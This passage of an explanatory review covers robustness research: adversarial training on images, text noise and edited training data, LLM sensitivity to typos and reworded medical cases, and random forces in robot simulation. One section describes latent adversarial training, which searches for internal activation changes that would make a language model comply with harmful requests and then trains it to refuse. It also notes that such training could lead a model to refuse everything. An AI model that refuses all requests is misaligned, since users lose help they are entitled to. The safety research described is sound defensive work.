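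The revised study, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (first version 2019), includes nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it is not divided by the best attainable accuracy. The table gives results for three ResNet-50 networks.

| Test | Ordinary training | L∞ training | L2 training |
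|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the JPEG encoding | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Local warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Grey bands with shifted colours | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Uneven pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average under attack | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
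| Clean images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training is the stronger baseline. But on this network, its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2 training. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the networks trained on a thousand times more images, all from an image generator, and the attacks had smaller limits. L2 training then scored 51.2% and L∞ training 51.5%.

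Both kinds of adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by at least 20 points, and the networks still failed almost completely against the coloured polygons. Some networks without adversarial training did better. DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, averaged 27.7% accuracy under attack and 86.1% on clean images. DINOv2 is much larger than a ResNet-50, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that adversarial training is not the only way to resist these attacks.

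Varied augmentation by itself offered little protection. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which had helped a lot on artistic renditions, scored 1.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-C correlate with scores on random versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behave more like attacks within a norm ball, so a classifier that does well on typical snow can still fail on snow optimised to fool it.

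On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training with an augmentation method called PixMix worked better against the unforeseen attacks than using either alone. PixMix scored 15.0%, L∞ training with a limit of 4 scored 37.3%, and the combination scored 45.1%. The combination also had higher accuracy on clean images than L∞ training alone (91.4% against 89.3%).

### Changes to shape and texture

Dunn and colleagues tested changes closer to meaningful shifts. They used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Its early layers control broad features, such as the shape of a building, and its later layers control fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. The researchers altered the values in chosen layers until a classifier gave a wrong label they had picked at random. Five people then judged whether the picture still showed the original object.

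In one case, a classifier labelled an image of a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted, a rocky outcrop appeared, and the trees and rocks changed slightly. A camera might record all of these changes at a real volcano.

The table shows the average size of the change that produced the chosen error. Higher numbers mean a more robust classifier, but numbers can only be compared within a column.

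| Classifier | Broad features | Intermediate features | Fine detail | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 networks 14 to 19 times more tolerant of changes to fine detail. But a change to broad features needed to be only about a third as large as before to fool them. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks, like the noise-trained ones that did badly in fog, had learned to depend more on broad features. If some of those features are spurious, the networks become easier to mislead through them.

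Adversarial training still helped when the search could alter every layer, because ordinary networks are very easy to fool through finer features. But the more accurate EfficientNet did equally well on that test without losing its tolerance of broad changes. The comparison covers only two adversarially trained networks, and both were much less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made no difference to robustness against broad changes.

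### Perturbations shared across a domain

Ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate perturbation for each image. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that work across a whole domain, such as all the cartoons in the training set. They reasoned that spurious features like style and background tend to recur within a domain. A pattern that misleads the model on many cartoons is more likely to exploit what cartoons have in common than the details of one picture.

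In their main method, each domain e has one perturbation δ_e, which is a weighted average of a few learned patterns:

δ_e = α₁δ₁ + … + α_kδ_k, with non-negative weights that add up to 1

The number of patterns, k, is between 5 and 20, far fewer than the number of images. A second method uses a single pattern per domain and keeps it simple by building each colour channel from the product of two thin matrices.

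Both methods were tested on five image datasets, each covering several domains, with one domain kept out of training. Average accuracy was 72.2% for the main method and 69.1% for the simpler one, compared with 63.7% for ordinary adversarial training and 63.9% for ordinary training.

Most of the 8.3-point gain comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour helps to predict its label during training but is misleading at test. Accuracy there rose from 28.1% to 65.4%, while the average on the other four datasets rose only from 72.9% to 73.9%. The researchers also used data from the test domain to choose their settings for Colored MNIST, so that result shows how well the method can work with good settings, which an engineer without such data might not find.

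Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They derive a lower bound on how much a linear model relies on the spurious feature, and show that under certain conditions this bound does not keep rising as the spurious correlation gets stronger. But the model's actual reliance can be much higher than the lower bound, so the bound doesn't prove that the method reduces reliance.

The experiments suggest that the structure of the perturbation matters. Accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 34.9% when the number of patterns rose to 200, and to 23.4% with 1,000 patterns. The improvement also depended on someone knowing how to sort the training images into domains, which makes these perturbations less generic than a separate norm ball around every image.

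### How adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why training against small changes can make a model rely more on spurious features. In the linear setting it studies, the right answer depends only on core features and random error. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information, so without an adversary, the best model gives them no weight.

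With an adversary, the loss for weights w becomes

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² ] = E[ (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² ]

The adversary always pushes the prediction further from the right answer, and ‖w‖* measures how far a change of size 1 can push it. Its value depends on the norm that limits the adversary. For an L1 limit, it is the largest absolute weight, because the adversary puts the whole change into the most influential feature. For an L2 limit, it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an L∞ limit, the sum of their absolute values.

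Suppose that in training a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core one. A model can then use only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), or split its reliance equally, with weights (½, ½). Both make the same predictions on clean data, but the adversary's power differs:

| Limit on the adversary | Core feature only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 |

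Under L1 and L2 limits, splitting the weight between the core and spurious features makes the model harder to attack, so training favours the split even though it puts half the weight on the spurious feature. Under an L∞ limit, splitting has no benefit because the adversary can change both features by the full amount. But if the spurious feature's scale is three times the core feature's, weights of (0, ⅓) give the same predictions and sum to only 0.33, so training under an L∞ limit favours using the spurious feature alone.

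Moayeri and colleagues then broke the correlation in simulated data. The model that could use all the features lost more accuracy than one restricted to the core features. They also compared twenty adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, including ObjectNet. The adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds, and the effect was stronger for L2 than for L∞ training. So L2 training may do worse than L∞ training when backgrounds change, even though it does better on average on ImageNet-UA.

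This argument depends on how much the ordinary model relies on spurious features to begin with. In the two-feature example used earlier to explain noise training, the ordinary model relied entirely on the spurious feature, so spreading the weight could only move some of it to the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues start from the opposite case, where the ordinary model doesn't rely on spurious features at all. Real classifiers probably lie in between, since they use backgrounds before any adversarial training.

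In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang examined the cases in between. In their model, a core attribute always matches the label and a spurious one matches it with probability ζ. Each attribute has a *separability*, the distance between its two groups of examples relative to the spread within each group. They trained one linear classifier on clean data, used it to create adversarial examples, and trained a second classifier on those. The test data had no spurious correlation.

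L2 perturbations generally lowered accuracy on the balanced test data. L∞ perturbations also lowered it when the spurious correlation was very strong and the spurious attribute was easier to separate than the core attribute. But they could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong and the core attribute was easier to separate. Standard adversarial training, which creates new perturbations at every step, gave a similar pattern.

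These results show that the harm is not inevitable, but they are hard to apply. They come from linear classifiers on artificial data, and the calculated gains are for a very small perturbation limit. An engineer would also need to know which features are spurious and how easily the model can separate them, which Wang, Pan and Wang say is difficult to measure in real images. With that knowledge, the engineer could probably train against the expected shift directly.

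### Adversarial fine-tuning in 2026

Adversarial training still has drawbacks, even with large pretrained models. In October 2026, Wang, Ding and Wang took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on L∞ attacks. They compared updating every parameter with their own method, which updates only the 5% or so of parameters with the largest gradients under attack. The table gives the main model's accuracy without an attack. The corrupted images have the same 15 kinds of damage as ImageNet-C.

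| Test images | No adversarial training | All parameters | About 5% of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 86.8% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 86.1% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 68.5% | 52.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 80.9% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 51.8% | 28.0% | 25.7% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images in all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, it fell 16 points on corrupted images and 22 on clean ones, which narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy even though the model became less accurate on both.

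Protection against the training attack partly survived the corruptions. When the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images were attacked, the model without adversarial training got none right, while the fully retrained model got 25.2% right and the partly retrained one 27.9%. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for a system that faces deliberate attacks in bad conditions, but not for one that faces only bad conditions.

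Wang, Ding and Wang also tested natural shifts. After updating all parameters, accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original test set to 72.8% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test images. After updating about 5% of parameters, it fell from 82.6% to 70.0%. They give no score on the new images for the model without adversarial training, so these results don't show whether adversarial training helped with the shift.

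### Perturbing a language model's internal values

Adversarial training is harder to apply to text because words are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "bank" cannot be changed by a similarly small amount, and searching over whole sentences is slow. However, a language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer turns these into new lists, called hidden activations. An engineer can use gradient search to perturb either kind of list, much as with pixels.

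*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the hidden activations. Let h be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it. The objective is

min over g and h of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Researchers have applied this method to large language models since 2024. In safety training, x might be a harmful request and y a refusal. The search looks for a change in the activations that would make the model comply, and training teaches the model to refuse despite that change. The training data also need harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

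The method could protect against unforeseen wording if different ways of making the same request produce similar activations. A small ball around one request's activations would then contain those of many rewordings that nobody had thought to include. But the ball extends equally in every direction and includes activations that no text produces, so some of the training may go into resisting impossible inputs. An unusual phrasing may also produce activations far outside the ball. If rewording changes the number of words, the two sets of activations don't line up position by position.

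Experiments on images give modest support for using internal values. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a training method that limits how much each image perturbation changes a classifier's hidden values, rather than its pixels. On a smaller version of their benchmark with 100 classes, the method scored 26.2% on the unforeseen attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best training within a pixel norm ball. The results of Dunn and colleagues suggest that the choice of layer will also matter, because changes at different depths of their generator had very different effects.

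A language model's resistance to perturbed activations is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that it will resist unfamiliar text. Testing its resistance to unfamiliar text requires real sentences of kinds left out of training. It also requires harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to check that the model has not become over-invariant.

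## Do misspellings and deleted words prepare language models for real variation in text?

Training on artificial misspellings can help a translation system handle real ones, especially if the artificial errors include missing letters, which are common in human writing. The same training has done little for slang and unfamiliar vocabulary. Deleting whole words at random is riskier because the deleted word may determine the correct answer. Training on careful human edits avoids that problem but often doesn't help with other kinds of edit.

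### Small changes to letters and words

The simplest text perturbations change individual characters. A program swaps two neighbouring letters, deletes one, inserts one or replaces one, sometimes with a letter from a nearby key on the keyboard. Other programs delete whole words or mask them by putting a blank in their place.

Even a small typo can change a model's input considerably. Most language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "The ending was not good", a tokeniser might treat "good" as a single token but split the misspelling "godo" into "god" and "o". The model then receives the token for a different word and has to infer the intended one from the rest of the sentence.

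Deleting "not" from "The ending was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. If the original came from a film review labelled "negative", the training program keeps that label for "The ending was good". If half of the training reviews consist of this positive sentence and half of the original negative one, and the program deletes each word with a probability of 10%, then one in eleven of the copies that read "The ending was good" has the wrong label. A well-trained model therefore gives "positive" a probability of 91% for that sentence. With a deletion rate of 50%, the figure is 67%. At the 10% rate, the model would get the positive sentence wrong only if the negative one were more than ten times as common in training.

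Masking avoids this problem when the task is to predict the hidden word, as in the pretraining of many language models, because the original word is still the right answer. The problem remains for a classifier that has to label "The ending was ___ good".

### Two translation studies with different results

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether training on artificial errors prepares a translation system for human ones. They translated talks into English from French, German and Czech. For the human errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, then replaced every word in the test that had a collected misspelling. This changed about 40% of the German words.

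Their artificial errors were swapped letters, scrambled words and typos from neighbouring keys. They applied the errors to every word that was long enough. The table shows German results for a network that builds a representation of each word from its characters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Test with natural errors |
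|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Fully scrambled words | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors | 31.3 | 31.6 |

We can calculate the share of the attainable gain from these scores, using clean text as the baseline and natural errors as the targeted training. The best artificial mixture achieved 8% of that gain in German and 7% in French, but it lowered the score in Czech. These shares may be too low, because the natural errors in training and testing came from the same list, so the network trained on them could have memorised particular misspellings.

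Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% reflected how words sound, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial noise did not directly imitate either kind.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got much better results on the same translation benchmark in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). They left 60% of the words in the training text clean and gave each word a 10% chance of each of four errors: a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap. They generated new errors on every pass through the data. On text with as many natural errors as possible, scores rose from 12.5 to 23.3 for German, from 11.5 to 19.4 for French and from 16.6 to 18.9 for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than 1 point.

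The mixture therefore recovered 50% of the score lost to natural errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. By the same measure, the best artificial mixture in the earlier study recovered 8% in German.

The type of error explains much of the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues trained German systems on one type of error at a time. Deletions raised the score on natural errors by 4.9 points and insertions by 2.5, but swaps raised it by only 1.6 and substitutions lowered it by 0.5. Removing deletions from the full mixture lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps barely changed it. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, so the network can't rely on fixed positions. Deletions also imitate the missing letters that made up about a third of the German errors in the earlier sample.

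The amount of noise may matter too. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word and used one fixed noisy copy of the training text. The second study kept most words clean, much as Rusak and colleagues kept half of their images clean, but it also used a different network design. Neither group trained on deletions in every word, so the effect of using less noise remains uncertain.

Noise training can also help much less when text contains few misspellings. On German text, it raised the score by 3.4 points when natural errors affected 9.7% of words, but by only 0.2 points when they affected 2.4%. On clean text, it lowered the score by 0.7 points. Training on typos is therefore worthwhile for a system that often receives badly spelled text, but much less so for one whose input contains only occasional typos.

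Another option is to correct the spelling before translation. When Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled German through Google's spell-checker and accepted its first suggestions, Google Translate's score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. In Czech, the corrections lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the spell-checker had to choose among many possible word endings.

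Noise training had no clear effect on the translation of Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. The posts contain few ordinary spelling mistakes. They differ from standard text mainly in new words and names, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random letter changes are very unlikely to produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead used knowledge of how people write online to imitate the kinds of noise found on social media, and recovered part of the lost translation quality.

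### Small edits that change the answer

Misspellings usually leave the right answer unchanged, so they can't show whether a model notices when the answer should change. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) measured this on ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well built contrast sets by making small edits to its examples, such as replacing "two dogs" with "three dogs" in a description of a picture. Most of the edits changed the right answer, and most took one to three minutes to make.

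The table shows five of the tasks. A model passes a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. The scores for numerical questions include partial credit.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Whether a sentence describes two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
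| Numerical questions about a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

In the last task, "with forks" belongs to "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", but "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser usually gave both sentences the same structure, whatever the final noun was.

The film reviews also point to over-invariance. The model was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to almost exactly the failure rate, so the model was hardly ever wrong on both versions of a review. Since there are only two possible labels, this suggests that the model gave both versions the same label in nearly every failure.

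The edited examples were not much harder for people. Human accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on the reviews, and the largest drop across the four tasks Gardner and colleagues checked was 6.8 points. But the models tested were strong models from around 2019, and their scores don't show how current models would do.

### Training on edited text

Such edits can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. The editors kept these words while reversing the opinion, so the words no longer predicted the label when the original and edited reviews were combined.

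A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 80% of original test reviews but only 51% of revised ones, which is about chance. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on both versions raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews to 95.1%. That score partly reflects practice on the same kind of revision, because the same pool of editors wrote the revisions in the training and test sets, and a classifier could tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time.

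Reviews from other sources give a better test. The table compares BERT models trained on equal amounts of data, about 3,400 reviews each.

| Test text | Original reviews only | Half original, half revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The revised data improved accuracy on all three new sources and lowered it by less than 2 points on the original one. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

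A follow-up study, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), used the edits to find out where random word noise does harm. It treated the words that editors had changed as core features and the rest as mostly spurious or irrelevant, then replaced one group or the other with random words in the training reviews. Replacing all the core words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

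This fits the earlier two-feature calculation, in which noise helped when it was added only to the spurious feature. But the measured gain was small and didn't appear for every model. With BERT, replacing the non-core words lowered accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 for the core words. So even when people have marked the important words, replacing the rest may remove useful context along with spurious clues.

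### When training on edits does not help

Training on edited text has worked less well in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa models, successors to BERT, trained on 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs with others trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The models trained on edited data did no better on text from a wider range of sources.

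Edited examples were still better than no extra examples, since the full set beat the 1,700 original pairs alone. But edited copies repeat most of the original text, so the edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, an engineer may do better to collect new examples.

The edited data also made the model worse on sentences containing an irrelevant negation. The researchers suspect that the edited examples strengthened a spurious link between negation and contradiction that was already in the original examples.

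*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why edits can fail to generalise. One example changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking", which changes the correct label. The word "two" appears once with each label, so it seems useless for the task, even though changing it to "three" would also have changed the label. The model therefore cannot distinguish a core feature that nobody edits from a spurious one.

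RoBERTa was trained on one kind of edit at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The columns show its accuracy on different kinds of edited test examples.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

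Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions by 4 points but lowered it by 14 points on changes to negation. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, transferred better. Training on narrow edits doesn't always do harm, though. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other kind of edit tested.

Joshi and He also worked out a linear case in which the core and spurious features are equally strong overall. In that case, editing only some of the core features is worse than not editing at all, unless the edited ones account for more than about 77% of the core signal (measured by the squared size of its mean). In their experiments, accuracy on text from other sources rose as they added more kinds of edit while holding the amount of data fixed.

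Coverage may explain the difference between the film reviews and the sentence pairs. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, so an editor has to change many of the relevant words, but changing one word is often enough to alter the relation between two short sentences. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) sought more variety by having a language model write looser revisions of reviews. The revisions improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than human edits.

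Edited training data may also help less when a model is better pretrained. In Joshi and He's tests on text from other sources, training on edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Gains on older models are therefore weak evidence that edited data would help current ones.

### Random noise in word embeddings

Engineers can also leave the text alone and add noise to the embeddings of its tokens. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did this during instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on example requests and answers. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, the noisy embeddings are

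x′ = x + (α / √(Ld)) · u

where each entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1, and α sets the strength. The total Euclidean length of the noise is about α/√3, or 2.9 when α is 5, however long the text is. Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful direction, but this method picks one at random and needs almost no extra computation.

Adding noise during tuning appeared to improve the model's answers considerably. The researchers tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from 2023, on a dataset called Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older model. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers 29.8% of the time after tuning without noise and 64.7% after tuning with it. Averaged over four training datasets, the rate rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

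Part of the gain came from longer answers. In the Alpaca experiment, noise increased the average answer from 375 to 1,062 characters, and evaluators tend to prefer long answers. But length did not explain the whole gain. With an earlier LLaMA model, asking for long and comprehensive answers raised the preference rate from 32% to 48%, while noise raised it to 62%. The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the noise-trained model in 88 cases, with 22 draws.

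Jain and colleagues think that noise stops the model from copying the exact wording and length of its training answers. The model trained with noise repeated less of that wording. It also had a slightly lower loss on a second instruction dataset, which is a small sign of better generalisation between datasets. Its accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests stayed about the same.

None of this shows that embedding noise protects a model against a meaningful shift. The preference test measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests. It didn't compare answers to the same request before and after a change in spelling, wording or content. The noise used in training was also too weak to imitate such changes. When the researchers looked for the token in the vocabulary nearest to each noisy embedding, it was always the original token.

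### Changed wording and changed content in recent models

Typos can still greatly reduce the accuracy of much newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares typos with inserted filler words and finds that the filler words barely affected accuracy. In a model with 70 billion parameters, swapped letters lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 13 points but had little effect on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Mathematics problems may be more vulnerable because they tend to state each fact only once.

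Keyboard typos hurt the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more when it reasoned before answering. Its accuracy fell by 14.7 points, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning turned off, though its accuracy on clean questions was nearly the same in both modes. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may handle typos better.

Simple changes to a problem's content can do less damage. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school mathematics problems with new names or numbers. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The new numbers changed the answers but not the method of solution.

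In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of change. They made two versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, keeping the edits as small as possible. The simple edit changed the answer but not the method, while the hard edit made the original method fail. The table shows accuracy for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
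|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must have been sitting beside the second and the second beside the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

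The drop on hard edits doesn't measure over-invariance alone, because many of the new problems are also harder, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out. From 20 wrong answers per model, the researchers estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from misapplied memories of the original problem or its method. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The design is still useful because it shows that the size of an edit is not enough to tell whether a model should change its approach.

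Medical questions are also difficult because patients describe the same illness in different ways. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) reports that language models handle misspellings and slang surprisingly well, probably because their training text contains plenty of both, but that irrelevant details can mislead them. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), researchers used a language model to retell medical cases in patients' own words and checked that the facts had not changed. Clinical language models were less accurate on the retold cases.

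Doctors' reactions are a useful standard for judging whether a medical recommendation should stay the same when the wording changes, since the answer is not always obvious. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares language models with clinicians on cases whose clinical content stays fixed while the patient's gender, the writing style or the format changes. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did in response to gender and style. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, found the same for gender and tone in a larger study of over 6,000 scenarios and 7,000 physician annotations. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians, and the altered text made this worse.

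These medical studies test how models react to changed text, not whether training on noise would make the models more consistent. There is little reason to expect training on random typos to help, because typos don't change a patient's tone or gender. Training on retold cases would be more direct, provided someone checks the facts in each retelling.

Random deletion could be harmful in training on medical questions. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) finds that models are less reliable when a question leaves out clinical information such as laboratory results. If a training program deletes a decisive test result and keeps the original diagnosis as the label, it rewards the model for guessing confidently, when the better response may be to ask for the result.

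## When do random forces prepare a robot for the real world?

Random forces can prepare a robot for the small errors of a well-calibrated simulator, sometimes better than methods that take much more work. But if the simulator draws a new force at every moment, the forces largely cancel out over time, so they prepare the robot poorly for a lasting change, such as a heavy load on its back. Drawing one random force for each practice attempt and holding it constant throughout solves much of this problem.

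### Training in simulation

Engineers often train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The program learns a *policy*, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. This takes far more practice than a real robot can easily get, and clumsy early attempts could break the robot. A physics simulator avoids both problems. In *HiLo*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025) took about three hours to teach a humanoid robot to walk by running 4,096 simulated copies at once on one graphics card.

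The simulator always differs from the real robot. Its masses may be slightly wrong, its model of friction too simple, or its motors quicker to respond than real ones. Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tried to overcome it with domain randomisation, giving the simulator new physical parameters in each *episode* (one attempt at the task). A policy trained this way was about as good at pushing objects on a real robot arm as in simulation.

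*Random force injection* is simpler. A simulator computes movement from an equation of motion, and the engineer adds one term to it:

M(q)v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + Σₖ Jₖ(q)ᵀfₖ + f_r

The vector q gives the positions of the joints and objects, v their velocities and v̇ their accelerations. M(q) describes masses and inertias, and c(q, v) covers effects such as gravity and joint friction. On the right, τ gives the motors' torques (turning forces, in newton metres or Nm). Each fₖ is an outside force, such as the push of a table, and Jₖ converts it into its effect on the joints. The new term f_r is a random force with a mean of zero, redrawn at every time step. The masses, friction and motor settings stay fixed.

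A random force can briefly have the same effect as a wrong parameter. Suppose a motor applies 10 Nm to a joint with an inertia of 2 kg m², which gives an acceleration of 5 rad/s². A random torque of −2 Nm lowers this to 4 rad/s², just as an inertia of 2.5 kg m² would. But at the next step the random torque may be +2 Nm, which raises the acceleration to 6 rad/s², as a lower inertia would. The effects also differ if the motor reverses, because the joint with the higher inertia would accelerate at −4 rad/s², while the original joint with −2 Nm of random torque would accelerate at −6 rad/s².

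### A test on a real arm

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared random forces with other methods on a real arm with seven joints. They used three tasks:

- reaching: move the hand to within 1 cm of a point above a table
- pushing: push a small block to within 3 cm of a target
- sliding: tilt a plate so that an object slides to within 2.3 cm of a target without falling off

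Each trial lasted six or eight seconds, and the hand or object had to be in place for the last half-second. The 469 trials on the real arm covered ten combinations of training method and policy design.

Randomising the simulator's physics meant choosing ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, which took several days. Random forces needed only 7 to 13 ranges, which the researchers set within a few hours. In both cases they ran a simple fixed program on the real arm and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. So the forces were generic in form, but their strength was based on measurements from the real arm.

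The table gives real success rates for policies without memory, which respond only to the current sensor readings.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Randomised parameters | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
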